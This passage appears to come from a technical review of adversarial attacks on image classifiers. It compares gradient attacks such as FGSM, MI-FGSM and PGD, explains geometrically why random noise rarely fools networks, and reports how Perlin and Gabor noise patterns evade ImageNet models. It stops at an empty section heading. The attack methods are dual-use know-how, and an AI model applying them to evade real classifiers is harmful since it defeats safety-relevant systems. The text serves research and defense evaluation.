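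Dong and colleagues tested the first half of this argument directly. Averaged over 1,000 images on Inception v3, successive perturbations had a higher cosine similarity under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM, meaning they pointed in more nearly the same direction. Transfer success also improved, more than doubling in most pairs of models, and peaked when μ was about 1. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the steadier direction, because Dong and colleagues also suggest that steadier steps produce perturbations with a larger ℓ2 length. In the one-pixel example, I-FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged while MI-FGSM uses the full ε. Some of the gain in transfer may therefore come from a longer perturbation, and a comparison at equal ε doesn't separate that effect from the effect of a better direction.

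### White-box success on undefended convolutional networks

The early results come from old networks and are mainly of historical interest. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an evasion rate of 87.15% for FGSM on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

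Dong and colleagues compared three of the attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, all of which their models labelled correctly, with an untargeted goal, ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, and ten steps for the iterative attacks. They didn't include PGD, but Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on Inception v3 at the same ε, with 1,000 pictures that their models almost always labelled correctly. The table gives attack success rates.

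| Network | Source | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Dong and colleagues | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | – |
| Inception v4 | Dong and colleagues | 61.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | – |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Dong and colleagues | 55.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | – |
| ResNet-152 | Dong and colleagues | 72.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% | – |
| Inception v3 | Lin and colleagues | 67.1% | 99.9% | – | 99.5% |

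Iterative attacks are consistently much stronger than single-step attacks. The table doesn't show which iterative attack is strongest, because at ε = 16 they all reach or come close to the maximum success rate. In the table, adding momentum does not weaken the attack in the white-box setting.

Kurakin and colleagues compared their iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM up to about ε = 48, then stopped improving. FGSM kept improving and brought accuracy almost to zero at ε = 128, but a perturbation that large also made the images unrecognisable to people.

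*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) tests attacks at different perturbation budgets on a small convolutional network for MNIST with a clean accuracy of 98.63%. Its PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start. The table gives approximate attack success rates, converted from the paper's accuracy figures.

| ε (0–1 scale) | FGSM | PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
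| 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 3.7% | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 14.2% | 23.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.15 | 39.0% | 67.1% | 28.1 |
| 0.20 | 71.7% | 93.9% | 22.2 |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 1.3 |

We would expect this pattern from the curvature of the loss. At small budgets the loss is nearly linear over the whole permitted range, so recomputing the gradient changes little. Mądry and colleagues likewise noted that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. The gap between the two attacks widens as the budget grows, then closes because both fool the classifier on almost every image. If anything, the table understates PGD's strength at the larger budgets. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel value by at most 0.20, so at ε = 0.30 many values can't reach the edge of the permitted range.

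Hummel and colleagues also repeated PGD with five different random starts at ε = 0.15, and accuracy varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%. The starting noise had almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it could still affect individual images, so keeping the best of the five starts for each image might lower accuracy somewhat further than any single run.

A larger network gives a similar ordering. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.48% on clean images to 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten steps of PGD, which correspond to success rates of about 79% and 98%. The attacks used an ε of 0.1, which on a 0–1 scale is about 25 levels out of 255. That is well above the budgets of 8 or 16 in most of the work discussed so far, although the paper describes the perturbations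 as minimal.

Korotkova and Katrutsa's results look like an exception because they gave the two attacks different budgets. At ε = 8/255, FGSM could change every value by 8/255, while PGD's changes to all 3,072 values could total only 8/255 (an ℓ1 limit). Accuracy on their ResNet-56 fell from 94.37% to 50.72% under FGSM but only to 94.24% under ten steps of PGD.

White-box access doesn't guarantee success, even on an ordinary network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on ballot-reading classifiers, found that PGD and MI-FGSM with the cross-entropy loss both suffered from gradient masking on an undefended ResNet-20. One version of the model kept a robust accuracy of 16% against MI-FGSM even with ε set to the full pixel range. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of such an unbounded attack as a warning sign of gradient masking.

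### What the attacker pays

FGSM needs one gradient per picture, or one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM need T gradients, typically ten, and MI-FGSM also stores one extra array the size of the picture. PGD needs T gradients for each start. In Korotkova and Katrutsa's timings on ResNet-56, running time grew roughly in line with the number of steps, and ten steps of PGD took about eight times as long as one.

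Ten or twenty gradients are usually plenty to attack an undefended network, but robust models require more. Mądry and colleagues' hardest test of their adversarially trained digit network used 100 steps from each of 20 starts, or 2,000 gradients per image. It lowered accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 93.2% for 40 steps from a single start.

Most attackers are limited more by access than by computation, and those without the target's weights have to compute their gradients on a surrogate model. The number of gradients per image stays the same, but restarts become much less useful, because the attacker can see which of twenty starts works best on the surrogate but can't tell which would work best on the target without submitting the resulting images to it.

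## Why unstructured noise seldom succeeds

Random-sign noise differs from an FGSM perturbation of the same size only in its direction. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image can be changed in 150,528 independent directions, and a random combination of them is almost parallel to the decision boundary. Noise therefore has to be much larger than a computed perturbation to push the image across the boundary.

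### How far a random pattern moves the score

A linear classifier computes the score s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. FGSM shifts this score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, because every pixel change moves the score in the same direction. Under random-sign noise, each pixel value contributes +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ with equal probability, and most of the contributions cancel. The total shift has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂.

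FGSM's advantage over a typical random pattern is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. For the three-pixel cat classifier, this ratio is only about 1.5, since FGSM produces a shift of 0.08 and a typical random pattern produces one of 0.055. The ratio grows with the size of the picture, because the FGSM contributions add up in proportion to d and the random ones in proportion to √d. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the average absolute weight is √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations, and the ratio is about √(2d/π). That is 44 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 310 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

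The exact ratio depends on how evenly the classifier's weights are spread across the pixel values. It reaches its maximum of √d, here 388, when all the weights have the same absolute size. It falls to 1 when the classifier's output depends on a single pixel value, in which case an attacker who chose the direction at random would be right half the time.

Trying more noise patterns helps little. The random shift behaves like a draw from a bell curve, and the largest of N such draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For 10,000 draws the formula gives 4.3, while the exact average is 3.9. A million draws raise the average only to 4.9. An attacker who tries 10,000 patterns can therefore expect a shift of about four standard deviations, compared with 310 for FGSM. Random noise would produce even a tenth of FGSM's shift less than once in 10²⁰⁰ draws.

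The same arithmetic gives the chance of success at a given budget. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that the smallest ℓ∞ budget that can change a linear classifier's label is |s|/‖w‖₁, which is also the budget at which FGSM starts to work. The table lists budgets as multiples of that minimum and assumes d = 150,528 and Gaussian weights.

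| Budget, in multiples of FGSM's minimum | One random-sign pattern succeeds | At least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 75 | 0.002% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 2% | 100% |
| 310 | 16% | 100% |

A single noise pattern succeeds at most 50% of the time, because half of all patterns push the score the wrong way. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, the last row describes a picture that FGSM could make the model misclassify by changing each value by 0.05 levels, far less than an 8-bit image can record. In a linear model, unstructured noise therefore works only on pictures that are already very close to the decision boundary, which would fit the low success rate of Co and colleagues' random-sign baseline.

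### Random directions and random subspaces

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out when the linear argument still applies to them. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest point on the boundary, which is the length of the smallest perturbation that reaches it. In d dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along the shortest path to the boundary, so an attacker who follows it needs a perturbation of length around √d · r. With 150,528 dimensions, that is about 388 times the minimum.

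This √d law gives an order of magnitude, and the required perturbation size varies considerably between directions. In the linear case, the perturbation must be larger than about 1.5√d · r for half of all random directions, even if the attacker can move either way along the line.

Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a random m-dimensional subspace. The best direction overall has a component of length about √(m/d) in that subspace, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length about √(d/m) · r. With m = 10, the factor drops from 388 to 123. With m = 0.01d, or about 1,500 of 150,528 dimensions, it drops to 10. A perturbation ten times as large as an invisible one may still be invisible, so a classifier that is highly vulnerable to gradient attacks is also vulnerable to noise that is almost entirely random and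 only mildly adversarial.

"Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" demonstrates a perturbation that hides a message in an image. The perturbation came from a subspace built from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 in the image. It was the smallest combination found that changed the label. The network classified the altered image as a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original. The √(d/m) law would predict a perturbation about 15 times the minimum, but strictly it doesn't apply here because a subspace made of words isn't random.

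Both laws hold for a curved boundary only if its curvature is small. An attacker moving nearly parallel to the boundary travels a distance ℓ = √d · r. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent plane by about ℓ²/2R = dr²/2R, which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2. The theorem therefore requires R to be at least about 5(d/m) · r, times a constant that is close to 1 for large m. This minimum is about 500r when m = d/100 but more than 750,000r for a single random direction.

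Computing this curvature for a real network is difficult, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the predicted distances instead. They used 1,000 images for each of four networks: two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. For subspaces from m = d down to m = d/100, the ratio of measured to predicted distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10. At m = d/100, the ratio for VGG-19 averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard deviation was larger, 0.34, for LeNet on MNIST, where d/100 is only about eight dimensions.

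Since these measurements stop at d/100, they support the √(d/m) law better than the √d law for a single direction. Franceschi and colleagues came closer to testing the single-direction case. They drew noise uniformly from balls of various norms and measured how large it had to be before 1.5% of draws changed VGG-19's label on 200 ImageNet pictures. Their theory assumes only that the decision boundary lies between two parallel planes near its closest point to the image. With a constant fitted on a linear digit classifier, their estimate closely matched the measurements for all the norms they tested. For ℓ∞ noise on a picture of this size, the estimate is 158 times the smallest adversarial change. This is lower than 310 partly because they required only 1.5% of draws to succeed.

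The estimate was also applied to images with reduced colour depth, because rounding pixel values adds an error that resembles uniform noise. As the theory predicted, VGG-19 gave most pictures the same label even when their colour depth was cut to three bits, although the pictures were visibly degraded.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of CIFAR-10 ResNets' decision boundaries near test images. They found much less curvature within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions. The boundary is therefore flatter in the directions that matter for the laws on random noise than in the directions an attacker would compute.

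Both laws assume that noise has no preferred direction. Franceschi and colleagues extended the analysis to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, which describes how strongly each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. With the total variance fixed at 1, the factor becomes ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂. Independent pixel noise spreads its variance evenly over all directions, so its factor is √d. If all the variance were along w, the factor would be 1, and the noise would be as effective as the best perturbation.

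Changing where the noise falls without regard to the classifier makes it little more effective. When Franceschi and colleagues confined Gaussian noise to the bright pixels of 30,000 ImageNet pictures, the noise mostly still had to be between ½√d and 2√d times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation before 15% of draws changed VGG-19's label. To do much better than independent pixel noise, a pattern has to favour directions to which the network is unusually sensitive.

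### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The √d law starts from a nearby adversarial example and concludes that random noise must be large. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue in the opposite direction, from errors in large noise to the existence of small adversarial perturbations:

1. A classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and leaves the correct label unchanged.
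2. Around the picture, the region where the classifier errs resembles a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary.
3. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to that boundary can carry the picture across. This part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has, so it exceeds the distance D to the boundary with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
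4. Setting this probability equal to μ gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance to the nearest error.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, on a 0–1 pixel scale. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of 2.33σ, or 0.23. A typical noise sample for a CIFAR-10 picture has length σ√d = 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, which is 24 times as far. In three dimensions, the error would be at the same distance, but a typical sample would have a length of only 0.17, because the length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions.

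Classifiers do make errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under that noise. Under the half-space relation, a misclassified image lies within a distance of 0.31 of each one.

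Reducing a classifier's error rate in noise does little to move the nearest error farther away. At σ = 0.1, cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error lay more than 5 away. In their view, adversarial examples need no strange explanation, because they appear about where we should expect given how often classifiers err in noise.

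### Does the error region resemble a half-space?

The conclusion depends heavily on the second premise. A classifier could misclassify every picture more than 5.71 away from the original picture and none closer. About 1% of the noise samples at σ = 0.1 land outside that sphere, so its error rate in noise would match that of the half-space example, even though it has no adversarial example within 5.71. An error rate in noise therefore can't prove by itself that errors lie near the original picture.

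Ford and colleagues tested the premise by finding, for each test image, the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the premise holds, the nearest error should lie 2.33σ from the image, and they searched for it with PGD. The distance they found was close to this prediction for most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ordinary networks and with networks trained on Gaussian noise.

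The distance to an error in an individual image can differ considerably from the distance predicted by its error rate under noise. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A PGD attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error only 0.024 away, with the label "indri".

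Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network showed the largest systematic departure from the half-space prediction. The nearest errors PGD found were farther away than expected from the network's error rate in noise. PGD might have missed closer errors, since a search only gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. But other researchers had confirmed this network's robustness, so the departure seems more likely to be real.

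That is slightly at odds with the finding by Paiton and colleagues that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter as well as more distant. But they measured bending at boundary points close to the picture, while the noise in Ford and colleagues' test lands many times farther out. A boundary can be flat near the picture and bend farther away.

Even an ordinary network's decision boundary is more complex than a single plane. A ten-class classifier with flat boundaries has at most nine around any image, so a search for the shortest mutually perpendicular perturbations that cross a boundary would find at most nine. Paiton and colleagues found 50 such perturbations on CIFAR-10 networks, and their lengths increased only slowly from one to the next. The half-space model may predict error rates under random noise well, but it omits many of the perturbations a gradient attack can find.

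An adversarially trained MNIST network does not follow this relation. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Digit images are nearly black and white, so a network can erase small changes by rounding each pixel towards one or the other, which makes its response far from linear.

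Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, offer a different account of why errors lie so close. They generated 60-by-60-pixel images of curves and trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of them to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. Because a program draws each curve, they could compute the right label exactly. The network was 98.75% accurate on clean test images but only 12.86% after a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15.

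They then attacked the parameters that define the curve instead of the pixels, so every altered image was still a drawing of a curve. Under the most effective attack of this kind, the network's accuracy was 94.8%. They conclude that most adversarial examples lie off the data manifold (the set of images the drawing process can produce), where the network never had to learn the right answer.

Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The half-space relation also predicts an improvement, since it implies that a network has no error within 0.15 of an image if it mislabels fewer than 3% of the noisy copies at that σ. Kindermans and Staats didn't compare error rates and distances image by image, so their experiment is consistent with the relation but doesn't test it. The manifold and half-space explanations are also compatible with each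 other, because training with noise both extends the manifold and reduces errors in noise.

### A bound for noisy pictures

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem that requires no assumption about the shape of the error region. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before, but it now measures distance from a noisy picture instead of the clean one. The bound is exact when the error region is a half-space. For the same μ, an error region of any other shape is at least as close to the typical noisy picture.

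In the example of the spherical error region, the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the centre, so it is only 0.17 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23. The theorem therefore shows that small adversarial perturbations exist around noisy pictures, but it does not settle whether they exist around clean ones.

For five networks, Ford and colleagues estimated these distances by running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per picture. The estimates were already close to the limit, so any large gain in robustness around noisy pictures must come from making fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, this reduction in errors accounts for most of the robustness that adversarial training added around such pictures.

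### Training on noise and training on attacks

If errors on noisy images and errors on adversarial images are connected, training against either should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with networks of the same design trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with many kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

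| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 75.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with shot noise by more than 23 percentage points, although the training included no such noise. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on noisy images even more but didn't help with blur. Both methods made the network considerably less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images, so neither gives general robustness. Training with stronger noise, up to σ = 0.4, reduced the overall score to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's score.

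Training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to small PGD perturbations, but adversarial training improved it more. Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that had already failed because of gradient masking, and none of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. They recommend testing new defences with noise because it takes little compute. This check can mislead, since the MNIST network would fail it despite resisting small perturbations.

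*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, supports only part of this. It tested 229 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on seven datasets. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the attack success rate of one uniform noise pattern per image, and the largest change to each pixel value is given on a 0–1 scale.

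| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 2.4% | 23.8% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 46.34% |

PGD training protected the network against noise, including Gaussian and Laplace noise, better than noise training did, even when the noise-trained network had trained on the type of noise used in the test. Noise training gave no protection against AutoAttack.

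Which network handles noise better depends partly on how success is measured, because the PGD-trained network classifies fewer clean images correctly. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of those correct images that stay correct under noise gives a rough accuracy over all images. With noise up to 0.03, that is 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network is ahead, 80% to 66%. Someone who expects only faint noise would still do better with noise training.

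The most likely reason noise training failed against AutoAttack, after helping in the earlier studies, is that the noise was too small relative to the attack. By the half-space relation, a low error rate in noise protects a picture only out to a few standard deviations of that noise. The attack in Kindermans and Staats's experiment covered less than two standard deviations of the training noise. Zhang and colleagues' training noise appears to have stayed within about 0.03, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.017. In a linear model of this size with Gaussian weights, FGSM with ε = 0.03 moves a picture about 1.3 straight towards the boundary, or roughly 77 of those standard deviations.

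*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) fits this explanation, since it reports that training with Gaussian noise gave more robustness to adversarial attacks at higher σ. Structured noise injected inside the network worked better than Gaussian training against medium and strong attacks, and combining the two worked best.

Scale probably isn't the only limit. Kindermans and Staats had unlimited data with perfect labels, and they point out that the same defence had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also weakened as their own images grew. Accuracy under attack fell from 92.84% to 88.52% at 120 by 120 pixels, with the attack enlarged to keep the change per pixel the same. Architecture also has an influence. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) cites evidence that vision transformers often lose less accuracy than ResNets on corrupted images.

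Zhang and colleagues got a misleading result when they tested a compromise that trains on the worst of several random draws. The network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but fell to 0.0% under an attack of the same length with a different loss, which suggests gradient masking.

Protecting a classifier against noise reduces its clean accuracy much less than protecting it against gradient-based attacks. Noise protection lowered the clean accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 by less than one percentage point, while PGD training lowered it by eleven. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives a similar contrast for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. If the model may fail on a fixed share of random perturbations, however small, the trade-off between robustness and clean performance vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but it remains if the model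 must resist the worst perturbation.

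## Patterned noise: Perlin, Gabor, Simplex and Worley

Unstructured noise rarely succeeds because it spreads evenly over all directions, and nearly all of them are harmless. Patterned noise covers far fewer directions. A procedural noise function turns a few parameters into a texture, and graphics artists use such functions to draw clouds, smoke and fog with little computation. The two kinds that Co and colleagues tested have four parameters each, whereas random-sign noise has a separate random sign for each of 150,528 values. Many of the procedural textures lie in directions to which convolutional networks are unusually sensitive.

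### Building a Perlin pattern

Ken Perlin devised the noise that bears his name in the 1980s, and film-makers were its first users. Co and colleagues build a pattern as follows:

1. Lay a lattice over the picture, with points λx pixels apart horizontally and λy pixels apart vertically. Give each point an arrow of length one in a random direction. Graphics programmers call these arrows gradients, but they have nothing to do with a classifier's loss.
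2. For each pixel, find the four surrounding lattice points. Take the vector from each point to the pixel, measured in lattice cells, and compute its inner product with that point's arrow. The result is positive if the pixel lies in the direction of the arrow.
3. Blend the four numbers into a single value p, first horizontally and then vertically. The weights come from the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t is the pixel's position within the cell, from 0 to 1. The curve is flat at both ends, so neighbouring cells join smoothly.
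4. Add finer copies of the noise, called octaves, each with half the lattice spacing of the one before. With Ω octaves, the sum is S(x, y) = Σₙ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λx, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λy), for n from 1 to Ω.
5. Pass the sum through a sine function, G = sin(2πφS), where φ is the sine frequency.
6. Limit the result to ±ε, add it to the picture and clip to the valid pixel range.

For example, a pixel might lie a quarter of the way across its cell and halfway up, with inner products of 0.25 and 0.5 at the bottom corners and 0.5 and 0.75 at the top. The horizontal weight is s(0.25) = 0.10, which gives 0.28 for the bottom pair and 0.53 for the top pair. The vertical weight is s(0.5) = 0.5, so p is 0.40.

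The sine function turns the noise's soft hills and hollows into bands, like contour lines on a map. Since p is always zero at lattice points, with φ = 36 and one octave the sine completes at least 14 cycles between the lattice point and the example pixel. If the lattice spacing is 60 pixels, that is one cycle every two or three pixels. The attacker can therefore get fine, sharp-edged stripes from a very coarse lattice.

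### Gabor, Simplex and Worley noise

Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch over the picture. The patch, or kernel, is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

The cosine produces parallel stripes that repeat every λ pixels, and ω sets their direction. The exponential makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre, and σ sets how quickly. Co and colleagues place copies of the kernel at many random points and add them together where they overlap. All the copies have the same parameters, so the texture is uniform.

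The fourth parameter, ξ, is the number of stripe directions in the average, from 1 to 12. With ξ = 1 all the stripes run the same way, and with larger values the texture looks similar from every angle. A final normalisation removes areas of low contrast, so the stripes have full contrast across the whole picture.

Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise with triangular cells instead of square ones. Each pixel's value is the sum of contributions from the three corners of its cell, and each contribution falls to zero at a fixed distance from its corner. This takes less computation than Perlin noise and avoids visible alignment with the lattice axes. Worley noise scatters points at random and sets each pixel's value by its distance to the nearest point, which produces a texture of irregular cells.

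### The success of a single pattern

Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters, and added 10,000 random-sign patterns as a baseline. They tested each pattern on the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images in untargeted attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. Random-sign patterns have the greatest ℓ2 norm that this limit permits, so a textured pattern can't outperform them by being larger.

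The table ranks the patterns of each kind by evasion rate on Inception v3, which had a clean error of 22.3%. The brackets show approximate attack success rates, calculated with the conversion formula. Submitting a single untested pattern is a no-query attack.

| Rank of pattern | Random signs | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% (5%) | 24.7% (3%) | 26.4% (5%) |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% (6%) | 39.9% (23%) | 47.2% (32%) |
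| Median | 27.0% (6%) | 49.1% (34%) | 57.7% (46%) |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% (6%) | 53.3% (40%) | 63.7% (53%) |
| Strongest | 27.9% (7%) | 61.8% (51%) | 73.2% (66%) |

The median Perlin pattern fools the network on nearly half of the images it had labelled correctly, more than seven times as many as the median random-sign pattern. The fooling rates of all 10,000 random-sign patterns are within two percentage points of each other, so it hardly matters which one the attacker draws. Perlin patterns vary much more, and a few do no better than random signs.

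The conversion formula slightly understates these rates. If a pattern corrected 5% of the original errors, the true rate would be 1.4 points higher, a difference noticeable only for random signs. Selecting the strongest pattern inflates its rate, but probably not by much, because the sampling error with 5,000 images is only about 0.6 points.

### The best of a thousand

Co and colleagues also counted an attack on an image as successful if any pattern of a given kind fooled the model, which allows up to 1,000 queries per image for Perlin or Gabor noise and 10,000 for random signs. The five models are VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a version of Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, which fine-tunes a network on gradient perturbations computed on other networks. The last column shows the results for one Perlin pattern applied to every image on all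 five models. Success rates are again in brackets.

| Model | Clean error | Random signs, best of 10,000 | Gabor, best of 1,000 | Perlin, best of 1,000 | One Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 57.1% (39%) | 97.7% (97%) | 98.3% (98%) | 86.7% (81%) |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 55.7% (40%) | 96.2% (95%) | 96.3% (95%) | 77.4% (70%) |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 46.8% (32%) | 89.2% (86%) | 93.6% (92%) | 73.2% (66%) |
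| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 38.7% (23%) | 81.1% (76%) | 87.0% (84%) | 58.2% (48%) |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 20.1% | 37.5% (22%) | 72.7% (66%) | 79.4% (74%) | 45.9% (32%) |

For Inception v3, the conversion formula gives success rates of 91.8% for Perlin noise and 86.1% for Gabor noise, close to the 91.6% and 86.1% that Co and colleagues measured directly. An image that the model mislabelled at first drops out of the count only if all 1,000 patterns correct it, which must be very rare.

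Sensitivity varies so much between images that none of the 1,000 Perlin patterns fooled Inception v3 on about 8% of the images it had labelled correctly. The images form two large groups, one where most patterns fool the model and one where hardly any do, with the rest spread between them. Perlin and Gabor noise affect much the same images. On any one model, an image's sensitivity to one correlates at 0.89 to 0.92 with its sensitivity to the other.

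Few of these errors look like near misses, such as mistaking one husky breed for another. Under a stricter count, an attack succeeds only if the true label drops out of the model's five most probable classes. On Inception v3, the best of 1,000 Perlin patterns pushed the true label out of the top five for 79.5% of images, compared with 18.0% for random signs and 6.3% without noise.

The same group's query attack searches for good Perlin parameters instead of drawing them at random. It succeeded about as often as random drawing but needed a small fraction of the trials.

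### Which patterns work best

Only some of the noise parameters matter much. For Gabor noise, wider stripes worked better. The stripe spacing λ correlated with the evasion rate at 0.52 or more on every model, and at 0.90 on the model trained with ensemble adversarial training. The correlations for the other three Gabor parameters were no higher than 0.16.

For Perlin noise, the lattice spacings λx and λy were only weakly correlated with evasion, at most 0.25. Evasion rose with the sine frequency φ on the four models without adversarial training, where the correlation was moderately high, and fell somewhat as the number of octaves increased. A higher sine frequency produces thinner bands, so finer patterns worked better on these models, the opposite of the Gabor result. On the ensemble adversarially trained model, coarse Perlin patterns worked better, as with Gabor noise.

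Co and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the two textures differ in character. But they report linear correlations for one parameter at a time, which can't show whether an intermediate band width works best or whether the effect of one parameter depends on another.

A pattern that does well on one model usually does well on the others. Evasion rates correlated at 0.80 or more between models, although for Perlin noise the adversarially trained model differed somewhat from the others. The single Perlin pattern in the last column is an example, but not a typical one, because its evasion rate on Inception v3 equals the highest among all 1,000 patterns. An attacker with no model to test patterns on couldn't expect to draw one as good.

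A follow-up paper, *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), used a smaller budget of ε = 12 and Gabor patterns with stripes in only one direction. It counted every image whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The table gives the median result for 1,000 patterns tested on 5,000 images.

| Model | Random signs | Gabor |
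|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% |

ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random signs but less sensitive to Gabor noise. Robustness to one kind of noise therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to another, even when the networks compared are both convolutional and trained on the same images.

The figures for random signs seem high compared with the 6% success rate on Inception v3 at the larger budget. This is probably because they include every changed label, even on images the model already mislabels. Such images often lie close to a decision boundary, where even weak noise can change the label.

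### Why the patterns might work

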